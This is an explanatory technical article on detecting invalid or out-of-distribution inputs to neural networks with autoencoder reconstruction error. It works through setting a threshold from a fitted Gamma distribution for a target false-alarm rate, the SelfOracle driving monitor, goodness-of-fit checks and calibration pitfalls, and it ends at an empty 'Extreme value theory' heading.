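# Detecting invalid inputs with autoencoder reconstruction error and a threshold set for a target false-alarm rate

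## What the method does and the terms it uses

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. After training on one kind of data, it tends to rebuild that kind well and other kinds badly. Engineers use the difference between the input and the rebuilt copy, called the reconstruction error, as a warning sign. If the error is large, the input probably differs from the data the system was trained on, and a second network that has to act on the same input may give a worthless answer. The system flags an input when its error exceeds a threshold. One common way to set the threshold is to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, and place the threshold so that this share of errors on normal data exceeds it.

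### Why a neural network needs a separate check

Ordinary programs can reject invalid inputs. For example, a square-root function written for positive numbers raises an exception when it receives a negative one. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with a neural network that classifies pictures of animals. Given a photograph of a car, the network returns the name of an animal without raising an error, because it accepts any array of numbers with the right shape.

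Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, attribute the difference to how conventional software and neural networks are structured. A conventional component first tests whether its input is valid, then runs either its functional logic or an error routine, and its specification reserves a special value for errors. A network usually has no such value among its outputs. Valid and invalid inputs pass through the same layers and activate many of the same neurons. Even if developers trained the network to respond to invalid data, its structure would not separate that response from its normal processing. This motivates a check outside the network that uses only the input.

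### Invalid and out-of-distribution inputs

Nominal data are the kind of data that engineers built the system to handle. An invalid input lies outside the system's intended domain. Riccio and Tonella consider an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from that domain. A valid input need not be realistic. For example, a digitally altered image of a dog may look absurd but still be recognisable as an animal.

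An out-of-distribution input is one that is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data, though a person may still understand it easily. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound scans. A scan showing an implant is out-of-distribution if few patients in the training set had one, and the network may mistake the implant for something that matters to the diagnosis. The scan is valid because a doctor can read it without confusion, so the sensible response is to have the doctor label it and add it to the next round of training. A picture that is not an ultrasound scan is invalid, and the system should give no prediction and raise an alert. They call a scan ambiguous if it is ordinary in every respect but carries too little information to settle the diagnosis. Taken literally,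 Riccio and Tonella's test would make an ambiguous scan invalid, since no doctor could label it with confidence, though it plainly belongs to the domain.

Training data can also contain inputs the system was never meant to handle. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 synthetic training images of runways against the landing conditions they had specified for a runway detector. Only 7,868 of the images, about 64%, met the conditions. They removed the rest, which would otherwise have been familiar to the network but outside its intended domain. The paper also distinguishes the set of inputs on which a given network is correct. A network can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones, and a check that uses only the input cannot detect the errors on familiar inputs.

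The literature uses the word "invalid" loosely. Dola and colleagues call an input invalid when it falls outside the training distribution, and Weiss and colleagues remark in a footnote that the word's meaning changes with the context. This matters because reconstruction error at best measures how unfamiliar an input is, while the people who use it often want to know whether the input is valid.

### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

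An autoencoder consists of an encoder f, which turns an input x, a list of D numbers, into a code z = f(x), a list of Z numbers, and a decoder g, which turns the code back into a copy, x′ = g(z). Training adjusts the weights of both parts so that x′ is close to x over the training data. Z is usually much smaller than D. An and Cho (2015) point out in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* that a network with enough hidden units could learn something like a lookup table. With a small code, the network has to use regularities that the training data share. The method assumes that it will therefore reconstruct inputs with other regularities poorly.

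The usual measure of the loss is the mean squared difference over all pixels. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, write it as follows for an image of width W and height H with C colour channels:

d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x[c][i,j] − x′[c][i,j])²

The sum runs over every channel c and every pixel position i, j. For an image of 66 by 200 pixels in three channels, the input size of the paper's driving networks, d averages 39,600 squared differences. Because d is an average, a small error across the whole image can outweigh a large error in a small area. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a faint blur that puts every pixel off by 0.1 gives an error of 0.01, while a strange object that covers 1% of the image and is reconstructed with every pixel off by 0.5 adds only 0.0025.

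Most of the work on input validation uses a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. Its encoder does not output a single code. For each element j of the code it outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and the code that goes to the decoder is a random draw, zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼηⱼ, where ηⱼ is noise from a standard normal distribution. The decoder in turn outputs a distribution over possible inputs. Training maximises, summed over the training data, the quantity

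L(x) = −KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) + E[ log p(x|z) ]

Here q(z|x) is the distribution over codes that the encoder assigns to x. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution over codes, normally a standard normal for each element. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The decoder's distribution p(x|z) gives the probability, or for continuous data the density, of the original input given the code, and E is the average over codes drawn from q(z|x). Kingma and Welling show that L(x) never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability of the input under the whole model, so raising L(x) raises a lower bound on it.

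The first term is a penalty for straying from the prior. With normal distributions on both sides it has a closed form:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

The first term is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, in which case the code carries no information about the input. The second term is higher when the decoder copies the input more accurately, and Kingma and Welling describe it as a negative reconstruction error. If the decoder outputs a normal distribution around x′ with the same fixed standard deviation s for every pixel, then log p(x|z) equals a constant minus WHC · d(x, x′) / (2s²). So s sets how much accurate copying counts relative to closeness to the prior. A small s gives sharper copies, possibly including sharper copies of inputs the detector should catch.

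### Reconstruction probability

An and Cho proposed a different score, the reconstruction probability, for the same kind of network. Their decoder outputs a mean and a variance for each pixel. To score an input, the program draws several codes from the distribution the encoder produces for it and decodes each one. The score is the average (log) probability of the original input under the resulting pixel distributions. Unlike with reconstruction error, a low value indicates an anomaly. One sentence in their paper states this backwards, but their algorithm has it right.

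Reconstruction probability, unlike reconstruction error, takes into account how variable the decoder expects each pixel to be. Suppose the copy of a pixel is off by 0.1. Reconstruction error adds 0.01 to the score wherever the pixel is. With reconstruction probability, if the pixel's standard deviation is 0.05, the error is two standard deviations. If it is 0.2, as it might be in foliage, the error is half a standard deviation and the penalty is sixteen times smaller. An and Cho also value the score for data that mix quantities in different units, where a sum of squared errors needs weights chosen by hand.

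They also claim that thresholds become objective, because "a 1% probability is always a 1% for any data". But for continuous values, a normal distribution gives a density, which can exceed one and changes with the scale of the data and the number of pixels. The score therefore doesn't show what share of nominal inputs would fall below it, and somebody still has to choose a threshold. Dola and colleagues use reconstruction probability in their method, DAIV (distribution-aware input validation), and choose the threshold using a second dataset that stands in for invalid inputs. Plain squared error remains common. Seldon's *Variational Auto-Encoder*, the documentation for an outlier detector in a software library, mentions both scores, but the detector supports only squared error. The documentation also warns that a good threshold is often hard to find.

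### The procedure

SelfOracle, the driving monitor that Stocco and colleagues describe, needs no examples of invalid inputs. Its procedure comes down to five steps.

1. Train an autoencoder on nominal data, normally the same data that trained the network it is to protect.
2. Run nominal data through the autoencoder and record the reconstruction error of each input. These are the calibration data. Ideally they played no part in training, since an autoencoder may copy its own training examples unusually well. SelfOracle takes the errors on the training set itself.
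3. Fit a probability distribution to the errors. SelfOracle fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve that covers positive numbers only.
4. Choose a target false-alarm rate ε, say 0.01, and set the threshold θ at the point where the fitted curve leaves a share ε in its upper tail.
5. For each new input compute the reconstruction error, and flag the input if the error exceeds θ.

Everything up to the last step happens before deployment. After that the cost per input is one pass through the autoencoder and one comparison.

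### False alarms, misses and AUROC

Suppose that such a detector, with ε set to 0.01, meets 1,000 new nominal inputs and 100 invalid ones. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged (error above θ) | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal inputs | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Invalid inputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A false alarm is a nominal or otherwise valid input that the detector flags. The table shows 10 among 1,000 such inputs, so the false-alarm rate is 1%, which matches the target. A miss is an invalid input that the detector doesn't flag. The table shows 40 among 100, so the miss rate is 40% and the detection rate is 60%. Steps 1 to 4 use only nominal data, so they can control the false-alarm rate (the table's first row) but not the miss rate (the second row). A detector can therefore meet its target false-alarm rate exactly and still miss most invalid inputs.

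Lowering θ raises both rates. For example, if a lower threshold flags 50 nominal and 80 invalid inputs, the false-alarm rate rises to 5% and the detection rate to 80%. The AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate for every possible θ. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen invalid input has a larger error than a randomly chosen nominal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Joining the points for the two thresholds to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.89. About 0.86 of that comes from false-alarm rates above 5%, where few people would run a detector. A good AUROC is therefore weak evidence about how a detector behaves at the chosen threshold.

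Papers name the errors differently, and the same phrase can mean opposite things. Stocco and colleagues count an alarm as the positive result, so their false positive is a false alarm. Riccio and Tonella count "valid" as the positive result, so a false alarm is a false negative. In driving tests, a miss is a crash or a departure from the road that happens without a timely alarm.

### Monitor and filter

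The first of the method's two uses is to monitor a system while it runs. SelfOracle monitors the camera images of a simulated self-driving car by comparing a moving average of recent reconstruction errors with θ, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm. When the average crosses the threshold, control passes to a human driver or to an automatic procedure that brings the car to a safe state. A missed invalid input may lead to a crash, while a false alarm annoys the driver. Dario and colleagues run their input checks before the runway detector, so rejected images never reach it.

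The method's other use is to filter machine-generated test images. Developers test image networks with programs that alter existing pictures, or create new ones, until the network makes a mistake. Some of the resulting images don't show anything in the network's domain, and a mistake on one of them is weak evidence about the network's quality. Dola and colleagues add that developers lose time separating these false failures from real ones, and that invalid images can inflate the coverage figures testers use to judge how thoroughly they have tested a network.

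*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem at SmartInside AI, a company whose software looks for faults in photographs of power grids. To prepare for Canadian customers, the company adds artificial snow to pictures from South Korea. The paper shows three snowy versions of one photograph. Experts would accept the first. The second is so white that even experts could not spot a fault in the power grid, and the third has snowflakes in places that make no sense. The paper uses the reconstruction error of a VAE as one of 13 measures for sorting such images. *XMutant* (2025), a paper on generating test inputs, uses SelfOracle as the only automatic check on generated images, with human assessors as a second opinion.

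The distinction between invalid and out-of-distribution inputs matters more for a filter than for a monitor. An unfamiliar but valid scene may well deserve an alarm from a monitor, since the network could fail on it. A filter that discards the same scene throws away a test that the developer hopes to find.

Evidence on how well the method works comes from statistical theory, analysis of what autoencoders can reconstruct, driving simulators, comparisons with human judges and trials on real equipment. The statistical theory mainly concerns whether the achieved false-alarm rate matches ε. Most of what is known about misses comes from experiments, whose results depend heavily on which invalid inputs the experimenters chose.

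## Fitting a distribution to reconstruction errors and reading off a threshold

Stocco and colleagues justify SelfOracle's Gamma distribution by reasoning from the errors of single pixels to the errors of whole images, but this reasoning is inconsistent with their own numbers. The fitted distribution may still describe the errors well enough to set a threshold, though comparing it with the data is the only way to tell.

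### From pixel errors to a Gamma distribution

Let uᵢ be the difference between the i-th of an image's D = 39,600 values and its reconstruction. Stocco and colleagues assume that uᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance σᵢ² that depends on the pixel and the channel. They made this assumption "with some reasonable approximation" in their 2019 preprint, but dropped that phrase from the published version. They conclude that the reconstruction error, e = (1/D) Σ uᵢ², follows a Gamma distribution.

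The step also relies on the unstated assumption that the pixel errors are independent. If they are, the simplest case is the one where every pixel has the same variance σ². The square of a standard normal variable has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and the sum of D independent squares has a chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom, which is a Gamma distribution with shape D/2. Multiplying a Gamma variable by a constant changes its scale but not its shape, so with equal variances e follows a Gamma distribution exactly.

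When the variances σᵢ² are unequal, the sum of the uᵢ² does not follow a Gamma distribution. Each uᵢ² is a Gamma variable with shape ½ and scale 2σᵢ², and a sum of independent Gamma variables is itself Gamma only if they all have the same scale. The usual approximation is the Gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the sum. *Explicit Gamma-Stein Bounds for Satterthwaite's Approximation* (Bailly, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to Welch, who needed it in 1938 to compare the means of two groups with different variances, and to Satterthwaite, who extended it to general weighted sums in the 1940s.

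The matching takes three lines. The square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance σ² has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so

mean(e) = Σ σᵢ² / D and var(e) = 2 Σ σᵢ⁴ / D²

A Gamma distribution with shape α and rate β has mean α/β and variance α/β². Its squared mean divided by its variance is therefore α, which gives

α = (Σ σᵢ²)² / (2 Σ σᵢ⁴)

The number of values D cancels. If all the variances are equal, the formula returns D/2. Unequal variances give a smaller value, because the few noisiest pixels then dominate the sum of squares in the denominator.

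Bailly and colleagues prove upper bounds on the distance between such a matched Gamma and the true distribution of the sum. The bounds are zero when all the scales are equal and grow as the individual scales move away from the matched one, which is a weighted mean of them. If half of the 39,600 values have four times the variance of the other half, the matched shape is about 14,560, and the bound guarantees that no cumulative probability is off by more than about 0.05. That is too loose to show that the Gamma is accurate in a 1% tail, though the real discrepancy is probably much smaller. In their simulations of a related sum, the variance of a correlated time series, the Gamma was always closer to the true distribution than a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

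The two-moment match is known to be inaccurate in the far tail. Zhang, Shen and Wu (2020), in *An efficient and accurate approximation to the distributions of quadratic forms*, call it adequate at a level of 5% but not very accurate for very small probabilities. They are interested in genetics, where a study of 20,000 genes requires a level of 2.5 in a million. Camera monitors don't use an ε that low, though Stocco and colleagues mention 0.001 and 0.0001 as acceptable levels. Even if the pixel errors behaved exactly as assumed, the Gamma would be more reliable at 5% than at those lower levels.

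### Estimating the shape and the rate

The pixel variances are unknown, so SelfOracle estimates the curve from the recorded errors of whole images. The Gamma density of an error e > 0 is

f(e) = (β^α / Γ(α)) · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe)

Here Γ(α) is a normalising constant, equal to (α − 1)! when α is a whole number. The shape α controls the spread of the errors relative to their mean, since the standard deviation divided by the mean is 1/√α. The rate β only sets the scale, and raising it squeezes the whole curve towards zero.

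Maximum likelihood chooses the α and β under which the recorded errors e₁, …, eₙ have the highest joint density. Treating the images as independent, the logarithm of that density is

n · [ α ln β − ln Γ(α) + (α − 1) · L − β ē ]

where ē is the mean error and L is the mean of ln e. The derivative with respect to β is zero at β = α/ē, so the fitted curve always has the same mean as the data. Putting this into the derivative with respect to α leaves one equation:

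ln α − ψ(α) = ln ē − L

The function ψ is the derivative of ln Γ, known as the digamma function. The right-hand side, call it s, measures spread. It is zero if all the errors are identical and positive otherwise, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. The left-hand side falls steadily towards zero as α grows, so there is exactly one solution. No formula gives it, but Newton's method finds it by repeating

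α_new = α − [ ln α − ψ(α) − s ] / [ 1/α − ψ′(α) ]

For a shape of 15, s is 0.0337, so the geometric mean of the errors is about 3.3% below their ordinary mean. The starting guess 1/(2s) gives 14.84, and one Newton step brings it to 14.998.

Treating the images as independent is convenient but inaccurate. Stocco and colleagues recorded their training laps at 10 to 13 frames a second, so neighbouring frames show nearly the same road. The estimate can still be reasonable, but it rests on much less information than the same number of independent images would provide, which matters for the later tests of fit.

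The published equations also contain a mistake. Stocco and colleagues define β as a rate, as above, but their log-likelihood contains the terms −nα ln β and −nē/β, which treat β as a scale (one divided by the rate), so they solve for β = ē/α. For a VAE on their driving data they report α = 15 and β = 392. If 392 were a scale, the mean error would be 15 × 392 = 5,880. Read as a rate, it gives a mean of 15/392 = 0.038, which agrees with the plot of errors in the technical-report version, where the axis runs from about 0.02 to 0.12. Passing 392 to a statistics library that expects a scale would give a threshold near 10,000, and the detector would never raise an alarm.

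### The threshold for a shape of 15

Let F(e) be the probability that the fitted Gamma distribution gives to errors up to e. In these terms the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

Expressing θ as a multiple of the mean error avoids the problem with β, because the multiple depends only on the shape α. The multiple is q/(2α), where q is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2α degrees of freedom exceeds with probability ε. For α = 15 and ε = 1%, q is 50.9, so θ is 50.9/30 = 1.70 times the mean error.

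| Target false-alarm rate ε | θ as a multiple of the mean error | θ for a mean error of 0.0383 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.46 | 0.056 |
| 1% | 1.70 | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 0.076 |
| 0.01% | 2.25 | 0.086 |

A monitor with a 1% target flags an image whose reconstruction error is at least 1.7 times the average for nominal images. Cutting the target from 1% to 0.01% raises the threshold by only a third, so small mistakes in the curve's tail cause large mistakes in the false-alarm rate.

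A value of θ is meaningful only for the autoencoder and data it came from. Elsewhere in the technical report, Stocco and colleagues illustrate the monitor on four laps with a threshold of 0.025. In their plot, a frame from the last lap, in heavy rain at night, has an error of 0.0588. That frame sets off the alarm at 0.025 but would not at the worked example's threshold of 0.065, so the plot probably comes from a different fit.

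The Gamma distribution describes the errors of single frames, but SelfOracle compares θ with their moving average, which varies less. If ten successive errors were independent, their mean would follow a Gamma distribution with shape 150, and the upper 1% point would drop from 1.70 to 1.20 times the mean error. Successive frames are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the monitor still raises fewer false alarms than ε suggests and is probably less sensitive to brief anomalies.

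### Why the shape is 15 and not 19,800

The pixel argument can be tested because it implies a value for the shape. If the errors of all 39,600 values were independent with equal variance, the shape would be 19,800. The errors of nominal images would then typically differ from their mean by about 0.7%, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate would be less than 2% above the mean. The reported shape is 15, which gives a typical deviation of 26%, so the predicted shape is too large by a factor of 1,320.

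Unequal variances can't explain much of the gap. If a tenth of the values had a hundred times the variance of the rest, the formula would still give a shape of about 2,350. For unequal variances alone to bring the shape down to 15, about 30 of the 39,600 values would have to carry practically all the error.

Correlation between pixels lowers α more. Zhang and colleagues note that a sum of squares of correlated normal variables is also a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables, whose weights are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (with independent pixels, these are the variances). The formula for α therefore holds with the eigenvalues in place of the σᵢ². When errors are correlated, a few large eigenvalues account for most of the sum, which makes α smaller. For example, if the image consisted of 30 square patches, each about 21 pixels on a side with a single random error shared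 by all its pixels in all three channels, α would be 15.

Reconstruction errors come in patches. In *Structured Uncertainty Prediction Networks*, Dorta, Vicente and colleagues (2018) call the assumption of uncorrelated pixels "strong and flawed". They point out that the errors mostly reflect the network's limits and gaps in its data, which follow the structure of the image, rather than random camera noise. Adding noise with the correlations their model has learned to a reconstructed face produces plausible fine detail, while adding independent noise produces a face covered in white noise. They make the same objection in a companion paper, *Training VAEs Under Structured Residuals* (2018).

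The other reason is that some scenes, such as a road lined with trees, are harder to reconstruct than others, such as a road under an empty sky. Each image therefore has its own expected error, and the variation in expected error between images adds to the variance from the pixels within each image. If the pixels within an image were independent with equal variance, differences between images would have to account for 99.9% of the observed variance. SelfOracle's training images come from three simulated tracks (a lake, a jungle and a mountain road), so their expected errors could differ widely.

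Another driving simulation gives direct evidence of this. Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021), in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, built a module that monitors a VAE's reconstruction error and takes over a simulated car when the error is about to climb too high. They trained one VAE on 72,000 images from an hour of obstacle-free driving through a town. They then set a threshold at each of five places in the town by looking at the nominal errors there, and chose 35, 38, 38, 32 and 29. (The numbers are large because they use a wider brightness scale than 0 to 1.) The network and the weather were the same at all five places, and only the street differed. A single threshold of 35 would have been higher than the one they chose at two of the places and lower at two others.

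We can't tell from the published figures how much of the spread in SelfOracle's reconstruction errors comes from correlated pixels and how much from hard scenes. This hardly matters for the threshold. Once differences between scenes account for a large part of the spread, the distribution of errors depends on which scenes the nominal data contain and in what proportion, and no theorem guarantees that this distribution is a Gamma. A Gamma may fit one set of errors and not another.

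### Other curves and rules of thumb

If the Gamma is only a convenient curve, other distributions are equally justified. A normal distribution is the simplest, although it gives some probability to negative errors. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the error is normal, has a heavier upper tail than the Gamma. An exponential distribution, which a telecom operator's detector uses, is a Gamma with its shape fixed at 1.

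The table gives θ as a multiple of the mean error, for errors that follow a Gamma distribution with shape 15. The fitted normal matches the mean and variance of the errors, the log-normal matches the mean and variance of their logarithms, and the exponential can match only the mean.

| Curve | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Gamma | 1.46 | 1.70 | 1.99 |
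| Log-normal | 1.49 | 1.78 | 2.18 |
| Exponential | 3.00 | 4.61 | 6.91 |

At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the choice between the two-parameter curves makes little difference. At 0.1%, the log-normal threshold is a fifth higher than the normal one. The exponential's 1% threshold for the SelfOracle example would be 0.176, which is higher than every error in the plotted histogram, so the false-alarm rate would be practically zero and many invalid inputs would pass. An exponential curve makes sense only where the errors spread as widely as the curve implies.

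Many detectors set the threshold at the mean error plus a multiple of the standard deviation, without fitting a distribution. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which uses simulated jet-engine sensor data, does this with the errors on the training set and gives 2.5 as an example multiplier. The rule is quick, and changing the multiplier trades false alarms against misses, but the false-alarm rate for a given multiplier depends on how the errors are distributed. A threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the mean flags 0.6% of nominal inputs if the errors are normal, 1.4% if they follow a gamma distribution with shape 15, and 3% if they are exponential.

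Setting the threshold at a percentile of the errors requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025), on attacks against networks of connected vehicles, uses the 99th percentile of errors on harmless training traffic, after trying percentiles from the 90th to the 100th. Stocco and colleagues reject this method for SelfOracle. They argue that high errors are rare in nominal data, so there may be few or no recorded errors above a fairly high threshold, and the estimated false-alarm rate would wrongly be zero.

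This objection is sound for small ε and small samples. For example, 1,000 calibration images are too few to read off the error that one image in 10,000 exceeds. The objection applies much less to SelfOracle, because Stocco and colleagues had 124,638 training images. At ε = 1%, more than 1,200 of them lie above the percentile, and even at 0.1% about 125 do. The images come from three cameras and cover only 41,546 distinct moments, many of them alike, so they provide less evidence than these counts suggest. At 1%, a percentile would still have been adequate, and it doesn't require assuming the shape of the distribution. The Gamma fit is more useful further into the tail, where there are too few errors to estimate a percentile, but for the same reason the fit can't be checked there against the same data.

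If the recorded data are known to contain some anomalies, one can fit a second distribution to their errors. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in MeV ultrafast electron diffraction* (2025) does this for images from a physics instrument, whose errors fall into two clusters. It fits either two Gamma or two Rice distributions (another family for positive quantities), one for normal images and one for anomalies. The threshold is the error at which the probability that an image is an anomaly reaches a chosen value, such as 0.5. Unlike a curve fitted to nominal data alone, this method can balance false alarms against misses, but only for anomalies like those already in the data. The paper recommends calibrating separately for each experimental condition, which in driving would mean a separate fit for each kind of road.

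Maguire and colleagues, for their part, let the user choose whichever distribution matches the data best. On their first stretch of road they fitted a Burr distribution of type III, whose cumulative probability is

F(e) = [ 1 + ((e − m)/b)^(−c) ]^(−d)

with c = 16.926, d = 1.115, location m = −0.103 and scale b = 25.985. The limit with 0.5% of the curve above it is 35.65. For the experiments themselves they used 35, chosen by eye, and according to the same curve 0.7% of nominal frames exceed that. So here the fitted threshold and the engineer's guess nearly coincide. The curve's tail differs from the Gamma's in kind. Far out, the Burr's tail probability shrinks like a power of e, and the Gamma's shrinks exponentially, which is eventually much faster.

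### Checking the fit

The published SelfOracle paper supports the Gamma distribution by overlaying the fitted curve on a histogram of the errors, and in the 2019 preprint Stocco and colleagues describe "good agreement" between the two. A histogram is a weak test of a threshold because nearly all its area lies in the middle, and the bars beyond the 1% point are so low that a tail twice as heavy as the fitted one would look much the same.

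The technical report adds three more plots. One compares the cumulative probabilities of the data and the fitted curve, and a P–P plot sets these probabilities against each other. Both squeeze everything beyond the 99th percentile into the last hundredth of the probability axis. The quantile (Q–Q) plot is the useful one for setting a threshold. It plots the sorted errors against the values the fitted curve predicts for the same ranks, so a perfect fit gives a straight diagonal line, and the points bend upwards at the right-hand end if the errors have a heavier upper tail than the curve.

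The axis labels of SelfOracle's plot show such a bend, since they run to 0.08 for the predicted values and 0.12 for the observed ones. Under a Gamma distribution with shape 15 and rate 392, an error close to 0.12 should occur at most a few times in 100 million images, but the training set has only about 125,000. The largest errors are therefore bigger than the fitted curve predicts. The thresholds for false-alarm rates of 5% and 1% may still be accurate, because they depend on a part of the curve with plenty of data. At 0.01%, a level Stocco and colleagues offer as an example, θ would be 0.086, and the achieved false-alarm rate could be several times the target.

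The Burr fit shows how this can happen without any visible sign in the middle of the data. Suppose Maguire and colleagues' curve is the exact distribution of their nominal errors, and we fit a Gamma to a very large sample from it by maximum likelihood. The fitted Gamma has a shape of about 93 and a mean of 26.3. Its shape is higher than SelfOracle's 15, as one would expect for a single stretch of road, though the networks differ too. The cumulative probabilities of the two curves never differ by more than about 0.03.

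| Target ε | Gamma threshold | Burr threshold | Share of nominal errors above the Gamma threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.9 | 31.0 | 5.2% |
| 1% | 33.1 | 34.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 35.5 | 39.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 37.7 | 45.0 | 0.2% |

If the Burr curve is correct, the Gamma threshold gives a false-alarm rate very close to the intended one at a 5% target, but five times the intended rate at 0.1% and about twenty times at 0.01%. The Burr curve is also only a fit, so the table doesn't show which curve is right for that road. It does show that choosing between two curves that look nearly the same on a histogram can greatly change the false-alarm rate when the target is low.

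Maximum likelihood does little to prevent this, because the equation for α uses only the mean error and the mean logarithm, and rare large errors barely change either. Suppose we replace 1% of the nominal images behind the SelfOracle curve with tunnel frames that each have an error of 0.12. Refitting lowers the shape from 15 to about 11.8 and puts the 0.1% threshold at about 0.084. Every tunnel frame exceeds that threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 1%, ten times the target, and all the false alarms occur in the tunnel.

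Statistical tests of fit can also miss a poor fit in the tail. The best known is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic OpenTURNS's *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov goodness of fit test for continuous data* defines, in essence, as the largest vertical distance between the cumulative curves of the data and the candidate distribution. Distances in the tail are necessarily small. If the true share of reconstruction errors above θ is 2% and the fitted curve gives 1%, the gap there is only 0.01. With 500 independent errors, the usual test at the 5% level rejects a curve when the largest gap exceeds 0.061, so it would normally accept the Gamma in the table above.

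With a very large sample, the test has the opposite problem and can reject a fit that gives a usable threshold. For 124,638 independent errors, the critical gap is below 0.004, and almost any smooth curve fitted to real data would fail. That critical value is also wrong for video frames, because they are not independent.

The standard tables also assume that the candidate curve was fixed in advance. According to Real Statistics' tutorial page *Hypothesis Testing*, they are too conservative when the parameters are estimated from the same sample, because the fitting has already pulled the curve towards the data. The test then accepts bad fits too readily. Lilliefors's table corrects this for the normal distribution. For a Gamma distribution, one can simulate the correction by drawing many samples from the fitted curve, refitting the curve to each, and recording how large the gap tends to be.

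The test also doesn't help much in choosing between curves. According to *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, a page in the documentation of the reliability software library, it accepts or rejects one distribution, and comparing several calls for other measures. Two of these, AICc and BIC, reward a high likelihood and penalise extra parameters, so they would be a fair way to decide whether the Burr's four parameters are worth having over the Gamma's two. But both add up the evidence from every data point, so a curve can score best by fitting the middle well, even if it fits the tails poorly. The Anderson–Darling statistic, which the documentation also lists, is better suited to setting thresholds because it gives extra weight to differences between the curve and the data in the tails.

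For setting θ, counting false alarms on held-out nominal images is more informative than any of these. The images should not have been used in the fit, and preferably come from whole drives that the autoencoder has not seen. If ε is 1% and 3% of the images have errors above θ, the threshold is too low for those drives, even if the histogram looked good. Counting separately for each road or track also shows whether the false alarms are spread evenly or come from a few hard scenes.

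## How far a target false-alarm rate can be trusted

The achieved false-alarm rate can be ten or even a hundred times the target, although the fitting contains no mistakes. The fitted curve may match most of the reconstruction errors but not their tail. The rate can also miss the target when the curve is right. The errors may come from the training data, where they are lower, or there may be too few of them. Successive frames may be too similar to add much information, and conditions may change after calibration.

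A given false-alarm rate produces more false alarms when the detector checks inputs more often. A camera that takes 12 frames a second produces 43,200 frames an hour, so a rate of 1% means 432 wrongly flagged frames an hour, and 0.01% means about four. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which sets a threshold on reconstruction errors to detect attacks, uses a target of 0.1% for data sampled every 10 seconds, or about one false alarm every three hours. A camera needs a much lower target to keep false alarms tolerable, which puts the threshold much further out in the tail of the error distribution, where calibration data are scarce.

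### Errors on the training data

An autoencoder reconstructs its training data better than new nominal inputs, so a threshold computed from the training errors is too low. Suppose the training errors follow SelfOracle's Gamma distribution with shape 15, and errors on new nominal images have the same shape but run 10% higher. A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate then gives 2.9%, one set for 0.1% gives 0.43%, and one set for 0.01% gives 0.06%. The achieved rate exceeds the target by a larger factor as the target gets lower.

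Setting the threshold from training errors is still common. *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024), on an autoencoder for the Mars rover Curiosity, uses the 99.9th percentile of the training errors to limit the number of samples that need investigation. *Postprocessing of Autoencoder Reconstruction Error for Detection and Diagnostics of Faults* (Moon, Kohrt and colleagues, 2025) reviews autoencoder detectors, including one with its threshold at the largest training error, one at the average of the five largest validation errors and one at twice the mean validation error. Only the last two thresholds use data that the network was not fitted to, and none of the three corresponds to a stated false-alarm rate.

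Holding data back does not help if the held-back data are near-copies of the training data. Junaid, Khan and Ahmed (2026), in *Unsupervised Detection of Underground Tunnels in Ground-Penetrating Radar Using Depth-Restricted Reconstruction Scoring*, trained an autoencoder on radar images of undisturbed ground to find hand-dug tunnels. They set aside a random fifth of the images for validation. Each image is a window on a longer survey, and neighbouring windows overlap by 94 to 97%, so a random split leaves most validation windows with a near-copy in the training set. Those windows probably have lower errors than new ground would, so a threshold computed from them would be too low. Junaid and colleagues took their thresholds from survey lines other than the one under test, the same precaution as holding back whole drives instead of random frames.

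### Extreme value theory

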